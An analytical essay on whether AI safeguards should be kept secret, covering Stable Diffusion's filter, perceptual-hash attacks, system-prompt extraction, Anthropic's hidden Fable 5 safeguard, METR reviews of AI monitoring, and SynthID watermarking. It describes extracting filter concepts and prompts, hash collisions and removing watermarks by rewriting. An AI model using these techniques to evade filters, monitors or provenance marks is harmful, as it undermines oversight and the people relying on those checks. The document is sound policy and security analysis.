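Before asking testers to bypass its classifiers, Anthropic told them how the classifiers worked. Other developers have hidden part of their filters, or part of the written instructions meant to do a filter's job. Outsiders usually found the hidden part when the developer had put it on users' computers or in the model's input. It is harder to tell whether they find secrets that stay on a company's servers.

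### The blocked concepts in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August 2022, with a filter that blacks out finished pictures that look explicit. The filter's code was public, but its developers concealed the list of concepts it blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) explain how the filter works and how they recovered the list.

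The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings. The developers had converted 17 phrases into embeddings and published only the numbers. The filter compares a new picture's embedding, a, with each stored embedding, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

If any result exceeds its concept's threshold, the filter blocks the picture. Three more hidden embeddings represent "special care" concepts. When a picture resembles one of these, the filter lowers its other thresholds.

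A phrase can't be read directly from its embedding, but anyone can run CLIP on a guess and check whether the numbers match. Rando and colleagues compare this to recovering a weak password from its scrambled form. The phrases were short and on a predictable subject, so there were few candidates to try. A word from a list of 10,000 provides only log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits of secrecy, compared with 128 for a typical key. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

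After they released the paper, someone told them that the list was already online in plain text, in a repository belonging to LAION, a group that compiles training data. Nothing linked to the list or indicated that Stable Diffusion used it, and the developers hadn't mentioned it when a user asked what the hidden concepts were.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the filter did nothing about violence or gore. No documentation described this gap, so a company building a product for children on Stable Diffusion might not have added its own filter. The list of concepts also helped explain the filter's mistakes. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or "a man", because the Trump pictures happened to have embeddings close to one of the blocked concepts.

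Hiding the list gave little protection. Rando and colleagues found a general way of wording requests that made the filter less reliable and required no knowledge of the list. People who had downloaded the model could also run it without the filter. The developers said they hid the list for a different reason, to avoid exposing users to explicit content. The researchers accepted this aim as valid but thought it did not justify the drawbacks.

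"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" recommended publishing each filter's design and known weaknesses, and removing unwanted images from the training data instead of relying on a filter afterwards. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, though it may not have been responding to the paper.

### PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ

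Three companies made different choices about similar image-matching systems, which allows a rough comparison. These systems look for known illegal pictures, mainly of child sexual abuse. A program reduces each picture to a short code, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with a list of codes from known images. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash only slightly.

| System | What its owner did with the design | How outsiders came to study it |
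|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft, 2009) | Licensed it to approved organisations | Descriptions and copies of the program had reached them by 2021 |
| NeuralHash (Apple, 2021) | Described it but did not publish the trained model | A developer extracted the model from Apple's software |
| PDQ (Facebook, now Meta, 2019) | Published the code | They downloaded it |

PDQ's hash has 256 binary digits. Under the threshold suggested in its documentation, two pictures match if no more than 31 digits differ. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, about 128 would differ, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold would be about 12 standard deviations below that average, so an accidental match would be extraordinarily unlikely. Real pictures have more in common than this assumes, so the actual rate of accidental matches is higher. Anyone can measure that rate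 because Meta published the program.

For about 12 years, outsiders could not check Microsoft's claims about PhotoDNA in the same way. Microsoft said that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash, which mattered because organisations exchange lists of these hashes. In 2021 Neal Krawetz, a specialist in image forensics, disputed this. Later that year Anish Athalye, who had helped break defences against adversarial examples, trained a neural network that turned the hashes of ordinary pictures into blurry but often recognisable copies. Companies went on using PhotoDNA, which could still help catch people who shared known images unaltered, whether or not its hashes could be reversed.

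On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded from customers' devices to iCloud. On 18 August, a developer published a working reconstruction of NeuralHash, the secret hashing program for these checks, using a model already in Apple's operating systems. Within hours, other people had made two quite different images with the same hash. This fits Pavlovic's argument that a program is hard to hide on a machine that has to run it.

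Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check any matches. It also planned to require about 30 matches before a person reviewed an account. Apple postponed the system in September and abandoned it in December 2022. Most of the opposition was about privacy, which better secrecy would not have addressed. The second hash never went into use, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

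*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) later described attacks on both PhotoDNA and PDQ. The researchers altered some pictures to match an unrelated picture's hash and others to avoid a match. PhotoDNA's restricted design therefore had no obvious advantage once researchers examined it. PhotoDNA went much longer than PDQ without a published attack, but before Apple's announcement few researchers outside the field had a reason to study either.

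Although Meta published PDQ, the list of illegal images' hashes can stay secret. Someone who has the program can calculate a picture's hash but can't tell whether that hash is on the list. The list works somewhat like a key, since its owners can add to it without redesigning the program.

### System prompts

Developers often control a chatbot with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt can give the chatbot a name and tone, forbid certain subjects, or tell the model to keep the instructions secret.

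Users have repeatedly gotten chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, published the prompt for Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, including its internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. Later that year Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito tested 11 models in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* and found that simple text-based attacks revealed hidden prompts with high probability. The researchers could also usually tell a real prompt from one that a model had made up.

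A system prompt is hard to hide for much the same reason as a program on a user's device. The model has to read the prompt to follow it, and the user is talking to the model. Even without the exact wording, a user can learn many of the rules by seeing what the chatbot refuses to do.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, included leaked system prompts in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use one as a security control. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that states a daily transfer limit of $5,000. If only the prompt enforces that limit, a customer who persuades the model to ignore its instructions can exceed it. The bank should enforce the limit in ordinary software that checks every transfer, because then knowing the figure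 would not help the customer get around it. OWASP also warns against putting passwords in a prompt, since a leak would expose them.

Some companies have stopped treating their system prompts as confidential. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publishing prompts lets outsiders notice such changes, as long as the published version is the one in use.

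### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The safeguard that weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers would have been much harder for users to extract, because it ran on Anthropic's servers and gave no sign of when it acted.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card, released with the model on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage. The safeguard covered "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems that prepare and run a model's initial training, the infrastructure for spreading training over many computers, and the design of specialised AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

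According to the card, the safeguard might weaken Fable's answers by changing the prompt before the model read it, adding a "steering vector" that pushed the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or altering the model's behaviour with a small amount of extra training.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The announcement promised that users would be informed whenever one of these filters acted. Someone who read only the announcement would not have known that a fourth safeguard worked differently.

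*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on the day of the launch. Ready had trained small AI models for a travel app and could not tell whether similar work would trigger the safeguard. Bad advice from Claude could mean that the model had misunderstood, that the problem had no solution, or that the safeguard had intervened.

The estimate of 0.03 percent was less reassuring for people in that position than it looked, because an average over all traffic can be tiny even if the safeguard often affects a few customers. If the affected organisations sent 0.1 percent of all traffic and accounted for every intervention, the safeguard would have acted on 30 percent of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they sent 1 percent of traffic, it would have acted on 3 percent.

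#### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

Anthropic had two aims, and only one of them explains the secrecy. One was to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might build equally risky models without similar precautions. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect people who ignored the terms. A visible block could also have done this.

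Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduces: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A robust filter takes time to build, but Anthropic thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin," someone who gets slightly past the filter still hasn't reached the dangerous material. If attackers cannot see where the filter begins to act, they cannot easily work their way past it, and the developer may need a smaller margin. Hiding the safeguard could therefore have spared some honest users a refusal.

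The UK's AI Security Institute attacked two companies' filters, and the only information it needed was their visible decisions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that a slightly worse answer is a much less useful signal, because an attacker would first have to work out that it was worse.

The essay then asks why, if silence was so effective, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity and biology. One possible answer is that a weakened reply may still contain something dangerous, so a developer who fears a single serious misuse would rather block the request or use a less capable model. Weakened replies can still slow a competitor down, since that does not require every answer to fail.

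One commenter on the essay predicted that a well-funded rival would study the pattern and soon recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the unrestricted model does not know what its answers should look like. That doubt is reasonable, since Desyatirikov's best evidence about Sonnet 5's watermark also came from comparing the model with how it had behaved earlier, and nobody outside Anthropic could do that for Fable 5. The safeguard was removed before anyone found out which commenter was right.

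#### What the secrecy would have done to research

Some critics objected mainly to the safeguard being hidden. Others objected to any limit on AI research, so making the safeguard visible would not have satisfied them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports concerns that the restrictions would prevent academic researchers from testing the model or using it for AI research in the public interest.

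A simple example shows how a hidden safeguard could mislead an evaluator. Suppose that Fable would solve 60 of 100 AI engineering tasks without the safeguard. If the safeguard acts on 30 tasks and halves the success rate on those, Fable will solve about

70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3 = 51.

The evaluator would report a score of 51 and attribute it entirely to the model's ability. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because the safeguard would presumably act on the same tasks again.

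Visible filters also disrupted tests of Fable 5, but evaluators could measure their effect. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, first including answers from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, and then counting refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18 percent by the first method and 55.56 percent by the second. Readers can use whichever figure suits their purpose, but Vals AI could not have calculated the second if the filters had been silent.

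Mistakes would also have been harder to correct. A chemist who gets an unreasonable refusal can report it, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that such complaints had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. A researcher whose work triggered the hidden safeguard by mistake would have had nothing specific to report. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but outsiders could not have confirmed that. If the safeguard had grown broader over time, users could not have distinguished this from an ordinary decline in quality.

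The safeguard posed a particular problem for AI safety researchers, whose experiments often resemble the work it targeted. The essay describes researchers who were reluctant to use Fable at all because they could not tell whether their projects were affected. The secrecy therefore discouraged even people whose requests the safeguard might never have touched.

#### The reversal

Anthropic announced on 10 June, the day after the launch, that it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, describes the replacement. In Claude's apps, flagged requests go to the latest Opus model and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal with a reason, unless they choose to have another model answer. The revised section lists the same examples of restricted work but does not estimate how much traffic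 the safeguard affects.

The revised card also mentions that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic monitored these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model and says that the version it launched did not increase such signs. The prototypes suggest that clumsy hidden interventions may also leave traces that users can notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls that earlier in the year developers noticed and complained about what they considered worse performance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which the company had changed without telling them.

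However, Anthropic revealed Fable's safeguard in the card, so nobody had to detect it from Fable's answers. Anthropic gave up the secrecy because of public criticism. The episode is strong evidence that users may reject this kind of secrecy, but very weak evidence about how long the secrecy would have survived a technical investigation.

#### False refusals afterwards

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. Some evidence about refusals has appeared since then, but most of it concerns other subjects.

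| Date in 2026 | Change to the safeguards | What Anthropic reported about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched | It blocked almost all biology questions |
| 11 June | Frontier AI safeguard became visible | More false positives were possible |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier | It flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests |
| 7 August | Engineers retrained the biology classifier | Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in tests |
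| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launched | Its cybersecurity filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch |

The early filters could be very broad. On the Wednesday of launch week, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer the next day. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, 20.9 percent of attempts triggered a refusal and a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The two figures can both be true because ordinary sessions contain far fewer suspicious-looking tasks than a demanding technical test.

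*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic had accepted many false refusals to avoid delaying the whole model. The company then rewrote the rules that define harmless biology questions, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. This shows that a developer can make a visible filter much more precise within two months. The cybersecurity filters had also improved by September, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says they were still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

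None of these changes measures the effect of making the frontier AI safeguard visible. One user reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in an AI paper, and said the answer was so good that they would have missed the switch without the notice. A single report cannot establish a rate, and comparing the days before and after would be almost impossible because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to it.

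### The filters nobody found

All these cases share a selection problem. They are known because someone extracted, leaked or disclosed a hidden part, so the list omits any hidden filter that nobody has discovered. It would look the same whether developers had hidden four filters and outsiders had found all of them, or developers had hidden 400 and outsiders had found four.

The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. Stable Diffusion's filter and NeuralHash were on people's own computers, where researchers could examine them for as long as they liked. Outsiders have much less to study when a filter quietly alerts an employee, and under Swire's conditions such a filter would stay secret longer if few people had reason to test it.

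The opposite error is also possible, because attackers may keep their methods to themselves, and a filter's owner may then believe the secret is safe after it has failed. So the known cases can't establish what proportion of hidden filters stay hidden, or what proportion of those still work.

A better estimate would require a list made before anyone knew the outcome. For example, a regulator could confidentially record 20 hidden filters on the day they went into use and check them a year later. If none had become public, the true rate of exposure could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent, since

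(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

Such a list would also need a test of each filter, because a secret can survive without protecting anything.

### Showing the details to auditors

A developer can share sensitive details of a safeguard privately with a regulator or an outside reviewer, who can then judge whether it works while attackers learn little. Two sets of rules allow this in different ways, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers both.

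The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out material that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the full documents. A developer may withhold parts of a model report from the office only if national security law requires it.

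California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to give that version routinely to an outside auditor, so it's possible that nobody outside the company has read it.

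These rules concern what companies write about their safeguards. They would not have enabled a researcher using Fable 5 to tell whether the model had weakened a particular answer.

Outside reviewers can help readers judge whether redacted material matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses companies' claims about their risks, has done this several times. METR staff saw drafts with and without redactions for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR promised to update its review if changes in the final public version affected its opinions.

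METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR states that, except where noted, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers could not learn this from the redactions alone, though they have to trust METR's judgement.

METR has not endorsed everything it reviewed using private material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public information, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that one category of risk was very low.

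METR's review of 20 October 2026 is the clearest example of withheld information changing an assessment of a safeguard. In it, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against people's intentions. Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was one of the safeguards in question. Anthropic had removed some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

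METR still agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader of only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Readers also needed those details to judge the monitor. Because Anthropic showed them to METR, the public could learn about the weakness without learning how to exploit it. But METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, and nobody outside the two organisations can check how it interpreted the examples.

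## Deployed watermarks: published methods, secret keys and access to detectors

Companies that watermark AI output can publish how the mark works without giving attackers everything they would want. Several now name or publish their method, keep the key secret and decide separately who may use the detector. Google DeepMind did this with SynthID-Text, the text watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It described the method in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported.

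### How SynthID-Text chooses words

*On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) illustrates the method with a model completing the sentence "My favorite tropical fruit is". The model gives mango a probability of 50 percent, lychee 30, papaya 15 and durian 5. Without a watermark, it would pick one of these words at random with those probabilities.

With a watermark, the software first combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number called a seed:

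seed = h(key, preceding tokens).

Here h is a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same inputs but looks random to anyone without the key. Google's *SynthID* documentation recommends using runs of five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. The software uses the seed to assign each candidate token a 0 or a 1. It then draws two tokens using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher number, choosing at random if they tie.

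Suppose that lychee and papaya get a 1, while mango and durian get a 0. The words with a 1 have a combined probability of q = 0.45. A word with probability p and number g wins with probability

p × (1 + g − q).

Lychee's chance rises from 30 to 46.5 percent, and mango's falls from 50 to 27.5 percent. A different seed might favour mango. Every word is equally likely to get a 0 or a 1, so over many seeds g and q average one half and cancel out, leaving each word with its original probability. But the odds do change for any one key and context, which is why outsiders could recognise the watermark in laboratory tests.

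The full method is a knockout tournament with many rounds, each with its own 0s and 1s. A 30-round tournament would need 2³⁰ entrants, more than a billion, for every token, so in practice the software adjusts the model's probabilities directly.

The detector needs neither the model nor the user's prompt. It uses the key to work out the 0s and 1s again for the words in the text, then checks whether there are too many 1s. Ordinary text should average one half. In marked text, the expected average for a round is

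(3 − C) / 4,

where C is the chance that two words drawn at that point are the same. In the first round of the fruit example, C is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, so the expected average is about 0.66. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the average is one half, the same as in ordinary text. This is why a watermark has little to work with in exact facts and computer code.

Omidi and colleagues cite a test, reported in the *Nature* paper, on 400-token answers from Gemma 7B. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found 85 percent of the watermarked answers, compared with 73 percent for the best earlier method.

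Publication also let outsiders examine how to score a text. The simplest score is the average of all the 0s and 1s, while the Bayesian score estimates the probability that the text is watermarked. Omidi and colleagues proved that using too many rounds makes the average less reliable, because late rounds add noise and hardly any signal, but that the Bayesian score avoids this problem. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another text watermark, uses a statistical score instead of SynthID's Bayesian detector because a false positive in a legal dispute could amount to a wrongful accusation. A company that kept its method secret would have to settle such questions itself.

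Other researchers have reused the design for different purposes. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) applies it to models that write genetic sequences. The design suited this use partly because each mark depends only on the tokens just before it, so the detector can work from any surviving stretch of a sequence.

### What the key protects

Google tells developers to store their watermark settings, including the keys, "securely and privately", because otherwise others could easily copy the watermark. Someone with a company's keys could produce text that the company's detector would attribute to its model. They could also check, as often as they liked, whether text they had edited still carried the watermark.

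Downloading the public code does not give anyone these abilities. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that each configuration needs its own trained detector. A person with the code can mark and recognise text from a model they run themselves, but cannot check for a mark that Google or Anthropic made with a different key.

A company can replace a leaked key, but it must keep the old one to recognise text already in circulation. Each extra key gives ordinary text another chance to set off the detector. With five independent keys and a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each, the overall rate would be

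1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent.

To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 percent, the company would have to lower the rate for each key to about 0.2 percent. Because a lower rate makes the detector miss more marked text, frequent key changes weaken detection.

The key does not prevent people from removing the mark. Google acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and says it did not design SynthID-Text to directly stop determined adversaries. Zhang and colleagues' proof implies that keeping the method secret would not have prevented removal either.

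### The three days before Anthropic named its method

On 11 August 2026, news spread of an Anthropic support page announcing a text watermark for Claude. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that models launched from 2 August would carry the watermark worldwide, and that it would remain in copied text and survive some editing. The announcement did not name the method.

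Outsiders immediately tried to work out how Claude's watermark worked. On 13 August, Montti (2026) wrote in *Why Anthropic's Claude Watermark May Be A New Text-Marking Method* that the watermark was "still a secret" but that Anthropic had given enough details to suggest how it might work. The next day Anthropic explained that it was using a version of SynthID-Text, so the title's guess that the method was new was wrong, or at least overstated.

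Those three days of secrecy cannot have protected much. Anthropic's explanation of 14 August still described watermarking as something future Claude models would do, so there was probably little or no marked text to attack. Attackers could have guessed SynthID-Text anyway, since it was one of the best-known candidates, and with enough marked text they could have used a published test to identify its general family for a few dollars. Diaa and colleagues had also found that attackers gained only about two percentage points by knowing which text watermark they faced. Anthropic may have delayed simply to write a fuller explanation, not to protect the watermark.

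Naming the method helped attackers in one way, by telling them which public code to practise on with their own keys. But that code had been available for nearly two years, so anyone who guessed the method correctly could already have started practising.

Naming the method gave users more evidence about whether the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. Anthropic said its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but outsiders could not check this. Once it had named the method, it could also cite the *Nature* paper, which reports that Google used the watermark on some of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These results are reassuring about the method, but they come from Gemini and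 cannot rule out a problem in Anthropic's version.

Naming the method gave researchers a specific claim to test and let writers explain the watermark more accurately. Desyatirikov's audit of Claude followed in September. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), published six days after Anthropic named the method, gives an example of a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily have been different, so even a whole paragraph may give the detector very little to count.

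Some of Anthropic's assurances still depend on details it has not published. The exact production settings remain private, according to Every. Anthropic says the mark cannot identify a user or organisation, but knowing which method it uses is not enough to confirm this, because a company could in principle give different customers different keys.

Anthropic acknowledged the watermark's main weakness. It said that light editing probably would not remove the mark completely, but that a rewrite replacing every word would. It added that it was then debatable whether the text was still AI-generated. That point is reasonable if a person rewrites the text, but much less so if another AI model does.

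By early December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that supported the watermark. It warned that the mark might be unreliable for six older ones under certain settings, which it named. This disclosure could help somebody avoid the mark. Without it, though, a fact-checker could not have known that a missing mark is only weak evidence that text didn't come from one of those six models.

### Who can use the detector

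Most people cannot check text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Regulators, journalists and researchers may apply for access to the detector. Anthropic also gives access to selected companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with EU law, and it plans to expand access over time.

Google has gradually given more people access to its detector for other media. Its 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list for the portal, which at that time accepted text, images, audio and video. Google next let anyone check images in the Gemini app. By then, more than 20 billion items had been watermarked, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

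Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the portal detects marks from services run by Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and that support for Apple will follow. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists images, video and audio among the files people can check there, but not text.

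| Mark | What its owner keeps secret | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text watermark | The key and exact settings | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI's text watermark | The key | Applicants whom OpenAI approves |
| SynthID in images, audio and video | The detector program, which people use through a website | Anyone |
| Signed file metadata | The key that makes signatures | Anyone with a compatible tool |

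A public detector helps most when people need an answer quickly. A local reporter who receives a suspicious photograph can check it before publishing, without applying for access or knowing anyone at Google. But someone trying to remove the watermark can use the same detector to check whether an attempt worked. In the BOWS contest, the best attack used about 100,000 detector queries per image.

How much an attacker can learn from a detector depends on the detail in each answer as well as the number of answers. A plain yes or no gives at most one bit of information, while a separate yes or no for each of 16 areas of a picture could give up to 16 bits. Google's 2025 portal highlighted the parts of an image or recording where a watermark was most likely to be. This could help a journalist find an AI-generated insertion in a real recording, but it would also help an attacker locate the watermark.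 A company can limit the risk by showing the public a simple result and giving details only to approved investigators.

Nobody appears to have measured how much the October opening helped either group. Comparing attacks before and after it would probably understate the effect of public access, because attackers already had other ways to query a detector. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, had noted that anyone could upload an image or video to Gemini and ask whether it was AI-generated. OpenAI's public tool could also check images and audio for SynthID. The new portal mainly made checking more convenient and covered more companies' marks in one place.

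The BOWS result does not directly show that SynthID is at risk either, because the contest used a different watermark and allowed many queries. A company can allow far fewer on its own website.

Text detectors carry a greater risk of false accusations, which is a separate reason to restrict access to them. A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 20 of 2,000 honest essays. Experts can weigh a flag alongside other evidence, but an anxious teacher might treat it as proof.

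### Signed metadata

Another kind of mark depends much less on secrecy. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets software attach a signed note recording where a file came from. Anthropic adds these notes to supported image files that Claude makes or processes, and says that camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same standard.

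SynthID-Text uses the same secret key to make a mark and to detect it, so a company that gave everyone the detection key would also let them forge the mark. A digital signature uses two related keys. The company signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that cannot be used to sign. If somebody changes the signed information, the check fails. The company can therefore publish the whole design, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, and let people run the check on their own computers. It cannot count or limit their attempts there, but unlimited checking does not help a forger, who still needs the private key.

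But a signature doesn't keep the note attached to the file. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. Someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as real doesn't need to forge anything, because a picture without a note looks like any other. The signature is more useful against someone who adds a false note to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated.

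Even a valid signature does not prove that Claude created the picture, because people also use Claude to convert files, and a converted file can carry Anthropic's signature even if the original came from elsewhere. The note reliably identifies who signed the file, but a reader still has to find out what Claude did to it.

Companies often combine watermarks and signatures because they fail in different ways. A watermark can survive a screenshot that strips the metadata, while a signature gives much firmer evidence when it is present. The EBU reports that OpenAI's checker looks for both.

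### What the EU code requires

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content agree to put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there. The Code exempts very short text but calls for a watermark in passages longer than 200 tokens. It notes that the watermark may be less reliable in these passages than in very long text.

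Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies are legally required to mark content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

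The Code affects each of the five possible secrets about a watermark differently.

| Secret | What the Code allows |
|---|---|
| That the company marks its output | The company has to provide a way to detect its marks, so it cannot hide that they exist |
| Which method it uses | It may keep the design private and offer the detector as an online service |
| The keys | It must normally protect its private signing keys, and need not publish its watermark keys |
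| Access to the detector | It must give the public access if the public may see the content, with a temporary exception for plain text |
| Whether a particular item carries a mark | Anyone with access to the detector can find out |

Under the Code's exception for text, a company may restrict access to its detector because the results could mislead people, but only until better methods become standard. It must still give access to experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups. Because the exception is based on reliability rather than security, the Code gives little support for keeping a reliable text detector private permanently just to stop attackers from practising on it.

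The Code requires good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could weaken a watermark, and it encourages measures such as query rate limits. But it also requires that regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups have free access with no limit on the number of requests. Many people belong to these groups, and an attacker who took over one of their accounts could get far more answers than an ordinary user could. Companies could not cap the account, so they would have to rely on spotting suspicious behaviour.

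By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together in at least one of several ways. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. This would save fact-checkers from trying every company's tool, but attackers could also use it to learn whose watermark they faced. Companies can instead use a common system that passes queries to the right detector, or run a shared detector with safeguards for confidential technical information.

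IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, expects the Code's rules on detectors to let outside developers build automatic checks that work even after an image has lost its metadata. It says fact-checkers currently have to upload images manually to each company's system. Automation would save them a lot of time but would also require detectors to handle many more queries.

Regulators can see more than the public. If they make a reasoned request, a company must give them its compliance documents and access to its marking and detection systems. EU law requires regulators to protect trade secrets. Outside researchers do not have the same right to see the design, so they may be able to measure how often a detector fails without learning why.

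The Code also requires companies to test their marks against ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping, and against deliberate copying, removal and modification. No benchmarks have been agreed yet, so companies can use their own tests. They choose which attacks are plausible, and the Code does not require adaptive tests, so regulators who review the results should ask how much the testers knew about the mark.
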